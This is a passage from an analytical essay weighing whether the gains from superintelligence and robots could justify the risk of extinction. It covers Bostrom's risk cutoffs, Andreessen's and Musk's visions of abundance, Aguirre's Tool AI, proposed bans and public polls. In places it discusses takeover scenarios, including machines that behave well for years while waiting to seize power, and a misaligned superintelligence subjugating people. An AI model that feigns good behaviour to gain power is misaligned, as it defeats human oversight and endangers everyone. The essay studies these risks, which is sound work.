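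Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient may live for several months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill them at once, but if it succeeds they gain many years in better health. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Most of that gain would come from medical research, so his argument supports very capable AI more directly than robots.

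His calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist already. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, the average person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching now then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

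(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40

Going ahead has the higher expected value whenever *x*, the probability of catastrophe, is below 97%. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% is one of the few published estimates clearly above this risk cutoff.

The cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the 40 people would otherwise have, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, the cutoff would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Karnofsky's 50% would then be above the cutoff, if he meant extinction. Better health would raise the cutoff again, to 67% if life after success were twice as good as life now.

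The cutoff also varies widely between individuals. For the same gain of 20 years, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a child with 70 years left should accept only up to 22%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favor an earlier launch.

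### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after making the system safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. In his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is how fast the risk falls. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 20%. The middle column uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, and the last column uses the actual world rate of about 0.75%.

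| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate | Best wait at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and if it improves very quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work.

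The difference between the last two columns shows a weakness in the model. Bostrom gets his annual death rate of 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. Among 8.3 billion people, that would be about 570,000 deaths a day, more than three times his own figure of 170,000. Most people alive now are fairly young and won't die for decades, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. If safety improves by 10% a year, his rate makes it best to launch at a 19% risk of extinction, while the actual rate makes it best to wait until the risk is 6%. That eleven-year wait is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The correction still weakens Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually short. It doesn't change the 97% cutoff, which depends only on the average number of years left.

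Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future than the near future. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting also usually favours a longer wait, except when success would make life much better, because impatient people then want the better life sooner.

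Many people would also refuse to gamble with years of life even when the average outcome is in their favour. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, even if winning also brought an extra year or $10,000. When Bostrom gives later years less value to reflect this, the best waiting times get longer, but he finds the overall pattern still holds.

The timing of a delay may matter more than its length. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects this to bring very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months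 or years just before full deployment. In some, people should even hurry towards AGI so that the period of rapid safety progress can begin earlier.

Pausing AI development requires someone to stop at the right moment. A leading company could use its lead to run extra tests, but Bostrom says such leads are currently only a few months. A longer pause would need a government order or an agreement between rivals, and he lists many ways these could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power might build up during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

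### What the surgery comparison leaves out

Bostrom leaves "arcane considerations and impersonal perspectives for future work". The arcane considerations include aliens and the moral status of digital minds, and the impersonal perspectives include the interests of future generations, who would never exist if AI killed everyone. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he has told critics that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He still thinks its implications are worth working out, since it may be part of a more plausible morality.

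Even on that view, the 170,000 daily deaths are a reason to cure disease and ageing by whatever means has the best chance, which may not be superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could make a much longer wait worthwhile. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. But he thinks new treatments would take a long time to get through trials and reach most of the world. His main calculations assume that no such breakthrough comes before AGI, so they are little help in judging whether money would save more lives in ageing research than in a race to superintelligence.

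The simple model also has only two outcomes, a long life or immediate death, so it leaves out subjugation. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable risk of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable risk of extinction. That follows only if the survivors have lives worth living. If failure meant 1,400 years of servitude, each as bad as a year of success would be good, launching would be worthwhile only if (1 − 2*x*) · 1400 > 40, which lowers the cutoff from 97% to 49%. If servitude could be worse than that, the cutoff should be lower still.

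### An end to poverty and drudgery

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a broader case for progress. He describes *The Terminator*, like *Frankenstein*, as a modern version of the Prometheus myth that makes people fear technology. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are falling and natural resources are limited, so he expects lasting growth to come from technology alone. Technology lets people make more with less, which lowers prices, and lower prices help buyers as much as higher pay does. He thinks all physical goods could become as cheap as pencils if energy and intelligence became cheap enough.

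Andreessen also believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Bostrom also counts the deaths caused by delay, but he weighs them against the chance that AI kills everyone. Andreessen gives no estimate of that chance in his manifesto. If he did, the same reasoning would apply to people who caused deaths by hurrying the technology.

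Robots are central to later versions of the argument, because AI without a body can't build a house or lift a patient out of bed. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) says that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, can take over monotonous or dangerous jobs and give people more time for what they love. Its ultimate aim is to eliminate scarcity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk promete que el mundo será una fiesta* reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said at Davos in January 2026 that an economy's output would be the average productivity of a robot multiplied by the number of robots. He predicted that there would be more robots than people, and such an abundance of goods and services that nobody could think of anything else to ask for. Sina's *马斯克再画饼！比起末日 AI、机器人更可能带来全民高收入* (2026) reports that on 3 December he again told Tesla's shareholders that AI and robots could bring high incomes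 for everyone.

Musk has a large financial interest in this future. Axios' *Musk* (2025) reports that he expects Optimus eventually to provide about 80% of Tesla's value. Tesla does not plan to deliver the robot to outside businesses until around the end of 2027, according to Kiến Thức's *Elon Musk tin robot Optimus sẽ xóa bỏ đói nghèo toàn cầu*. Even so, the basic claim is plausible. If robots could do nearly all physical work, the world could produce enough for nobody to be poor.

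It is less clear whether everyone would get a share. Kiến Thức objects that if a few companies or individuals own most of the robots, the wealth may not reach everyone else. Musk's formula gives the size of the economy but not how people would divide it. Andreessen answers with the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces and the rest goes to society. This is a good reply for past inventions, but most of the people who benefited from cheap cars and computers bought them with wages, which robots might take away.

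Andreessen expects people to keep their jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one and spend the time operating. The principle gives reason to think people would find work in an economy of superior robots, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on, because nobody would pay a person more than it cost to have a robot do the same job.

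Musk has been less consistent. El Cronista quotes him as saying that AI and robots will replace all jobs and that work will become voluntary, like growing your own vegetables. But at the White House in September, he argued that AI would increase the demand for human labour (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). If jobs do disappear, people will need another source of income, and two of the best-known advocates of abundance disagree about what it should be. Musk speaks of a universal high income, while Andreessen rejects even a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into zoo animals farmed by the state.

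404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* argues that Andreessen is fighting a straw man, because most reasonable people already like technology in general. Someone can be grateful for vaccines and electric light and still object to a particular machine. In his manifesto, Andreessen says that he isn't a utopian and that he believes in testing ideas and making changes at the margin. That approach is sensible for faulty products, since people can withdraw them and try again. It offers much less protection against a failure that ends human control, because nobody could correct it afterwards.

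### The country that abstains

Andreessen also warns in his manifesto that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. Casado and Neuberger (2025), in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, published by his firm, apply this warning to robots and China. They argue that a lead in robotics tends to grow by itself. The country with the most robots at work collects the most data about real tasks, uses it to train better robots, and can then put even more of them to work. Manufacturers also learn from being close to their suppliers and customers, as they are in Shenzhen and Shanghai.

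Casado and Neuberger's main example is the harmonic reducer, a type of precision gear used in humanoid robots' joints. Two firms, one Japanese and the other German-Japanese, used to hold 95% of the world market between them. A Chinese company, Green Harmonic, now sells comparable gears for 30% to 50% less and has over 30% of the Chinese market. Casado and Neuberger think China's advantage in robotics could soon become "virtually insurmountable". They compare relying on Chinese robots to buying all of America's critical telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

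They want the United States to drop rules that require companies to get permission before trying out robots, and to build a supply chain with Germany, Japan and South Korea. Andreessen similarly argues in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, June 2026) that many of the biggest barriers to progress come from regulation, policy and infrastructure rather than technology.

But China can use the same argument. If each country speeds up because the other might, neither gains much of a lead and both have less time to make their machines safe. If humans then lost control of those machines, it would hardly matter which country had built them. Defenders of racing can answer that stopping alone would be worse, since the technology would arrive anyway and a rival would control it. Bostrom adds that parties to an international ban might cheat, leaving development to secret programmes and the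 least cooperative states.

This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against a joint pause. Bostrom himself thinks that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were about to appear, they might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily. Inspectors could check that the biggest computing centres were idle. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, but it would give neither country a lead.

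Competition also justifies less risk than its advocates sometimes suggest, because a country gains factories and weapons only from robots that obey it. Most of the machines that worry Casado and Neuberger are industrial robots that follow instructions. A government could subsidise gear factories and approve warehouse robots quickly while testing very capable AI thoroughly before letting it direct robots. Fast production and thorough testing conflict when the tests take longer than the country's lead lasts, which is also when Bostrom's pause would be hardest to keep.

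### Rule by our successors

Andreessen assumes that people will stay in charge and all the machines will work for us. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the opposite and was not dismayed. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observes that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture still depends on people to sustain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Kulveit and colleagues see much the same change as a danger, because a culture that no longer depends on people may stop serving them.

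Moravec thought people might be able to join the machines. In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), he says a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He therefore looked for ways people could take part as equals, including transferring their minds into machines. He also responded to fears of extinction, saying in a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University that robots would continue humanity and would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children does its parents.

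Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) defends this comparison by imagining that some of our descendants live in space and others on Earth. The two groups might become rivals, but nobody today has an evolutionary reason to favour either, since both would descend from us. The essay argues that AIs are also our descendants, which will explore new kinds of mind as the space settlers would explore new places, and that general hostility towards them is therefore a mistake.

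A person can reject that hostility and still fear a takeover. Children normally outlive their parents without killing or imprisoning them, so the comparison fits a gradual change in which people live out their lives and leave the world to machines, but not one in which machines seize it from people still living in it. It also matters whether the machines would experience anything. Moravec believed their awareness would develop into consciousness comparable with ours. If he was wrong, our successors might fill the universe with activity that nobody enjoyed.

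Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a more recent case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argues in four steps that digital intelligence, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
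3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The last step is the most doubtful. Zador and LeCun would say that being intelligent doesn't make something want power, and many brilliant people don't want it. Sutton could answer that machines don't need to want power, because people will give them control of whatever they manage best. But even if all four steps are sound, they show only that succession will happen, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly.

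Sutton's reasons for welcoming it are separate. He sees four stages in the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. People can have intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could improve it deliberately. Sutton thinks we should be proud of making that possible. Today's AI doesn't fit this description very well because developers train it rather than design it, so we might hand over the world to beings that nobody really understood.

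Patel accepted the four steps but objected that kinship doesn't guarantee goodness. Nazis were human too, he said, and people would be right to worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atomic bombs, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. He suggested that people at least try to give AI good values, as parents do with their children, without planning its whole future.

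Sutton doubted that there are values everyone could agree on, and thought it presumptuous for one species to insist on controlling the distant future. But he agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said it was very important that any change be voluntary. That condition rules out a takeover, which by definition happens against human wishes. It would allow a succession that people chose, but Sutton didn't say how billions of people who disagree about how to run the world could choose one.

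## The view that progress does not justify the risk

Sutton would accept a world run by machines only if people agreed to it. Opponents of taking the risk often start by pointing out that nobody has yet asked the public. They also argue that extinction would destroy far more than the lives of people now alive, that nobody could reverse a takeover, and that machines too limited to take over could provide most of the benefits. Few of them deny that the gains from going ahead could be enormous.

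### Everyone who might have lived

The best-known argument from future generations is in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which starts from the number of people the universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, a vast region of space that includes our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

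Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years but has a 10% risk of destroying itself first. Cutting the risk to 9% raises the chance of that future from 90% to 91%, which would be worth a wait of up to 11 million years. Bostrom likewise says that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth more than 10 million years of delay. Even if people stayed on Earth and could last only another million years, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 11,000 years.

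This is a very strong argument for waiting, but only if waiting makes humanity safer overall. If nuclear war and engineered diseases carried a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that superintelligence would remove, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The argument also doesn't support a permanent ban, since one that kept people from ever reaching the stars might itself be an existential catastrophe. And he writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines, so Moravec could reply that little would be wasted if our mechanical successors filled the galaxies with happy lives.

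Someone who holds the person-affecting view rejects the argument at an earlier step. They think a person who is never born doesn't miss anything, so extinction is bad only because it cuts short the lives of people who exist. In 2003 Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years each for six billion people. On this view, extinction would be a huge disaster, but roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it wouldn't automatically take priority over everything else. Bostrom added that if some living people might survive to enjoy radically better technology, people who hold this view should also care about getting it quickly. He works out the trade-off between speed and extinction risk in detail in a 2026 paper.

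The person-affecting view also has a problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so within a few generations these policies change which people exist. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste that will leak in 300 years, and the policy also changes who is alive by then. The victims would otherwise never have been born, so on this view the government seems to have harmed nobody, which most people find very hard to believe.

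But counting all possible lives equally also leads to strange results. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least as much as 100 million human lives. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls warning that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took such reasoning literally.

People can care about future generations without giving them that much weight. One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper imagined a superintelligence that would give 3% of people 1,400 years of life and kill the other 97%. Bostrom's simplest model treats this offer as equal to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Nearly everyone would find the offer monstrous, but anybody who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because under the offer the surviving 3% could have children.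 Bostrom replied that the model shows when launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable, and that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance. That seems right, but it means that higher life expectancy can't justify the gamble by itself.

### Imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed

Häggström wrote *Full speed ahead!* partly to answer that paper. He complains that Bostrom, whose earlier work made future generations central, has published an analysis that omits them and left the rest for later. Bostrom can reply that he is only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for which part he publishes first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the rest is published.

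Häggström also objects that Bostrom's calculation is about people's well-being, which may differ from what they want. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that few would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, and a person with a terminal illness might answer differently. It would be drastic paternalism to risk killing people for a benefit they had declined, even if, as someone could argue, people are confused about what is good for them.

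His last complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Philosophers have long struggled to say when one person may put another at risk. Robert Nozick, an American defender of individual rights, discussed the problem in 1974. If you may not shoot me without my consent, it seems you may not play Russian roulette on me either. But driving to work also puts strangers at some risk, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid nearly everything.

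The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that people have a right not to be exposed to risks, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Roads roughly meet this condition. Drivers endanger you, but you can drive too, and an ambulance can reach you when you are ill.

It is much harder to show that a race to superintelligence meets this standard. If the machines cured ageing for everyone, everyone who survived would gain. But the owners would probably gain most, and nobody could avoid the danger by staying at home, which does protect people from some of the danger of traffic. The risk also can't be equally worth taking for everyone. By Bostrom's own reasoning, old people should accept much more risk than children, so a launch that suited the old could be against children's interests.

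Defenders of progress can answer that a ban is also imposed on people without their consent. About 62 million people die every year, and a woman dying of motor neurone disease never agreed to a ban on the machine that might have cured her. One reply is that the disease would kill her, whereas a developer who launched a deadly machine would kill everyone else. This difference matters, but it isn't enough on its own, because we would rightly blame a government that banned a safe and effective vaccine, even though a virus caused the deaths.

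The better reply is that superintelligence isn't yet known to be safe or effective. Regulators make patients wait for new drugs even though some die waiting, and most people accept this because untested drugs can kill. A dying patient is sometimes allowed to take an experimental drug, but not to give it to everyone in her town.

The objection succeeds against a demand for unanimous consent, since one person could then condemn others to die of curable diseases. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, and calls instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A long ban could require the same majority. Children still couldn't vote, and a majority could gamble with the lives of people who voted no, but majority consent is easier to defend than leaving the decision to a few companies.

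### Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting has value even for people who aren't especially cautious, because a mistaken delay can usually be corrected later but a mistaken launch may be final. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a model to show how much waiting is worth.

They imagine an economy with many sectors, such as farming, banking and schools. Each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event that they call a disaster. In their main example:

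1. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average.
2. When it arrives, each sector that has switched has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.
3. The harm in a sector that is using the technology is between one and five times what the sector produces with it.

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year is greater than

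chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × value lost by being stuck

At the start, the chance of a disaster this year is 20% times 1/20, or 1%. Multiplying by the 50% chance of being stuck gives 0.5%, so the sector should switch if the yearly gain is more than 0.5% of the possible loss. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none is coming, so the original 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40. As it falls, more sectors should switch, starting with those where the harm would be smallest. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to spread through the whole economy.

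If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. The most surprising result is that faster growth can justify slower adoption. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does more harm when things go wrong. The other is that faster growth makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The result holds only where the harm would exceed the benefit. In sectors where the possible harm is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

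Private companies would switch to the new technology too early, because they receive the extra output but bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more about it. This might mean using robots to clean offices now but waiting before using them to run power stations.

The model is about damage to an economy that survives, so it probably understates the case for caution about a takeover. If people could never take back control, the chance of being stuck with the machines would be 100% instead of 50%, and the harm could be far more than five times what the machines produced.

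The model may be too reassuring because it treats years without a disaster as evidence of safety. The machines Karnofsky describes would behave well for years while they waited for a chance to seize power, so forty years without a disaster would prove much less than the model suggests. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, in which case it could be better to experiment in a few sectors. This fits Bostrom's view that much of the best safety research will become possible only once AGI exists. Waiting is valuable if people spend the time on research and careful trials, but it may teach them little otherwise.

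Another economist, Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards works better in many situations than restricting them in advance. Liability works well for accidents such as a robot dropping a crate on someone's foot. But it can't deter a company from causing a disaster that no court would survive, and even a smaller disaster could do far more damage than the company could pay for.

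### Could limited machines provide most of the gains?

The case for refusing would be much easier to accept if people didn't have to give up much, and Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that they don't. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for limits on AI. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can build machines with one or two of these properties but should not combine all three at or above the level of the best humans.

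Aguirre calls the permitted machines Tool AI. One example is AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players but can't do anything else. An ordinary robot could be limited in a similar way. A strawberry-picking robot has to find ripe fruit and handle it gently, but it doesn't need to understand company law or plan for next year. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, Aguirre says researchers could also combine several tools into a more powerful system whose parts people can check. He wants mathematical proof that the most important safeguards work, such as the ability to turn a system off.

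Aguirre admits that it would take longer to cure all diseases this way, and calls this "a real cost". If limited AI took 20 years longer to cure disease and ageing, roughly 1.2 billion people would die in the meantime. A 10% risk of extinction means about 830 million expected deaths among people alive today, so anyone who counted only those deaths might prefer the risk. If the delay were two years, about 120 million people would die, and waiting would look much better. Nobody knows which delay is closer to the truth. Aguirre answers that people who wait can still build AGI later if they learn how to do it safely, but this would not help those who die before then.

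Limited machines would also bring less leisure. *Engineering the future* predicts that they would displace many workers, but far fewer than AGI would. Musk's promise that work will become voluntary depends on robots that can do nearly everything, and so does the industrial explosion.

The most common reply is that general systems will outcompete tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will prefer machines that can act for themselves because no one has to spend time approving each step. They can also learn more efficiently by choosing what to try next. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and Aguirre agrees that companies see an enormous prize in replacing the workers who produce it. A tool that doubles a lawyer's productivity doesn't offer that prize, because the client still has to pay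 the lawyer.

Specialised robots wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. The same general AI in a data centre can control both a strawberry-picking robot and a robotic forklift, even though their bodies are completely different. Adapting one such system to both would often be cheaper than developing separate software for each.

The reply shows that Tool AI would probably lose in an open market, but Aguirre proposes a regulated one. He wants governments to track the computing power that companies use, cap the amount anyone can use to train or run an AI system, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so he thinks governments could enforce this through the supply chain. However, they would have to revise the cap regularly, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same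 chips. A country that adopted the cap alone would also face the same competition from other countries that a company now faces from its domestic rivals.

### What opponents of the gamble ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty that stops the development of more powerful AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 outside international monitoring. They also want to ban the publication of research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, and they want countries to destroy an illegal data centre by force if nothing else works. These measures make sense for people who are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but someone who puts the risk at 5% may reasonably worry more that bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre would start a war.

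The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, asks for less. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes its call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably. The public buy-in condition is close to Häggström's demand for consent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015. The statement is short enough for people with very different politics to sign, but it doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

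Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, and efforts to reach international agreements. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) explains that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a level far above that of a simple factory arm but one that the leading models had probably reached by 2023.

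Some people who build AI support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

The bill's definitions are its weakest part. Under the summary, a system is superintelligent if it can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that one of these traits is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. If so, the ban would cover AI that companies already use. Some supporters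 might welcome that, but it is a much bigger step than banning systems that don't exist yet.

A permanent ban also goes further than most arguments for caution. Waiting is valuable because it lets people change course after learning more, and the Statement on Superintelligence allows for this. Congress could repeal the law, however, so the ban may not be permanent in practice.

The bill hasn't passed either chamber. The day before its release, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Critics say China would continue while America stopped. Sanders answers that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev over nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China could negotiate over AI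 now. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Casar has also proposed a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

### Does the public accept the bargain?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said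 this of promoting innovation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", but he was most worried about losing his job.

Far fewer people want to stop developing AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes another September poll, in which most people worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. Yet most expected it to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to end its development. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

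Support for a ban is higher when the question is about superintelligence. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted figures in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited, at least for now. The Future of Life Institute, which published that survey, asked people to choose between opposing statements, so the result may depend a good deal on how it worded the alternative.

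None of these pollsters asked people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for a much longer life or an end to poverty. They also surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. The polls are good evidence that the American public hasn't agreed to a race to superintelligence, but they don't show whether most of humanity would agree to a slower and safer attempt, which is the consent that Häggström asks for.

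## How much risk could the gains justify? The economic models

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for a richer or longer life. Their answers range from roughly 1 in 100,000 to anything short of certain death. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how quickly extra wealth stops making life better, how much a year of life is worth, and whether the machines would also make lives longer.

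### What robots and AI have added so far

Economists have measured real but modest gains from robots. In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that industrial robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour of work. Over 14 years, that would make workers about 5% more productive than without robots. Robots also lowered prices, and total employment did not fall significantly.

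Industries that were already successful might have bought more robots, so Graetz and Michaels looked at industries whose tasks robots could most easily take over. *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, a summary from the labour research institute IZA, reports that these industries adopted more robots, but that their productivity had not grown significantly faster beforehand. This suggests that the robots caused the later gains.

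Some workers can lose out even when total employment holds steady. In work with the economist Pascual Restrepo, Daron Acemoglu, who built the model of slow adoption with Lensman, describes how machines take over old tasks while new tasks for people appear, though the new work may not go to the people who lost the old tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation can explain 60% of the changes in the distribution of American wages since 1980.

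AI has so far added little to output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres has raised output by only about 0.3%. Spending on them has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about three-quarters of that pays for imports, which don't count towards output. The stock market boom has also encouraged spending, and together the two effects have raised output by about 0.6%. The estimate leaves out productivity gains from using AI, which Furman calls "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity and jobs, though they think most of the transition is still ahead.

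Gains of this size could justify hardly any risk of extinction. The case for taking a large risk depends on what much more capable machines might do.

### Jones's first model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that people can run for as many years as they like. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate *g*, but the AI has a probability *δ* of killing everyone each year. Running it for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then enjoy the same standard of living forever.

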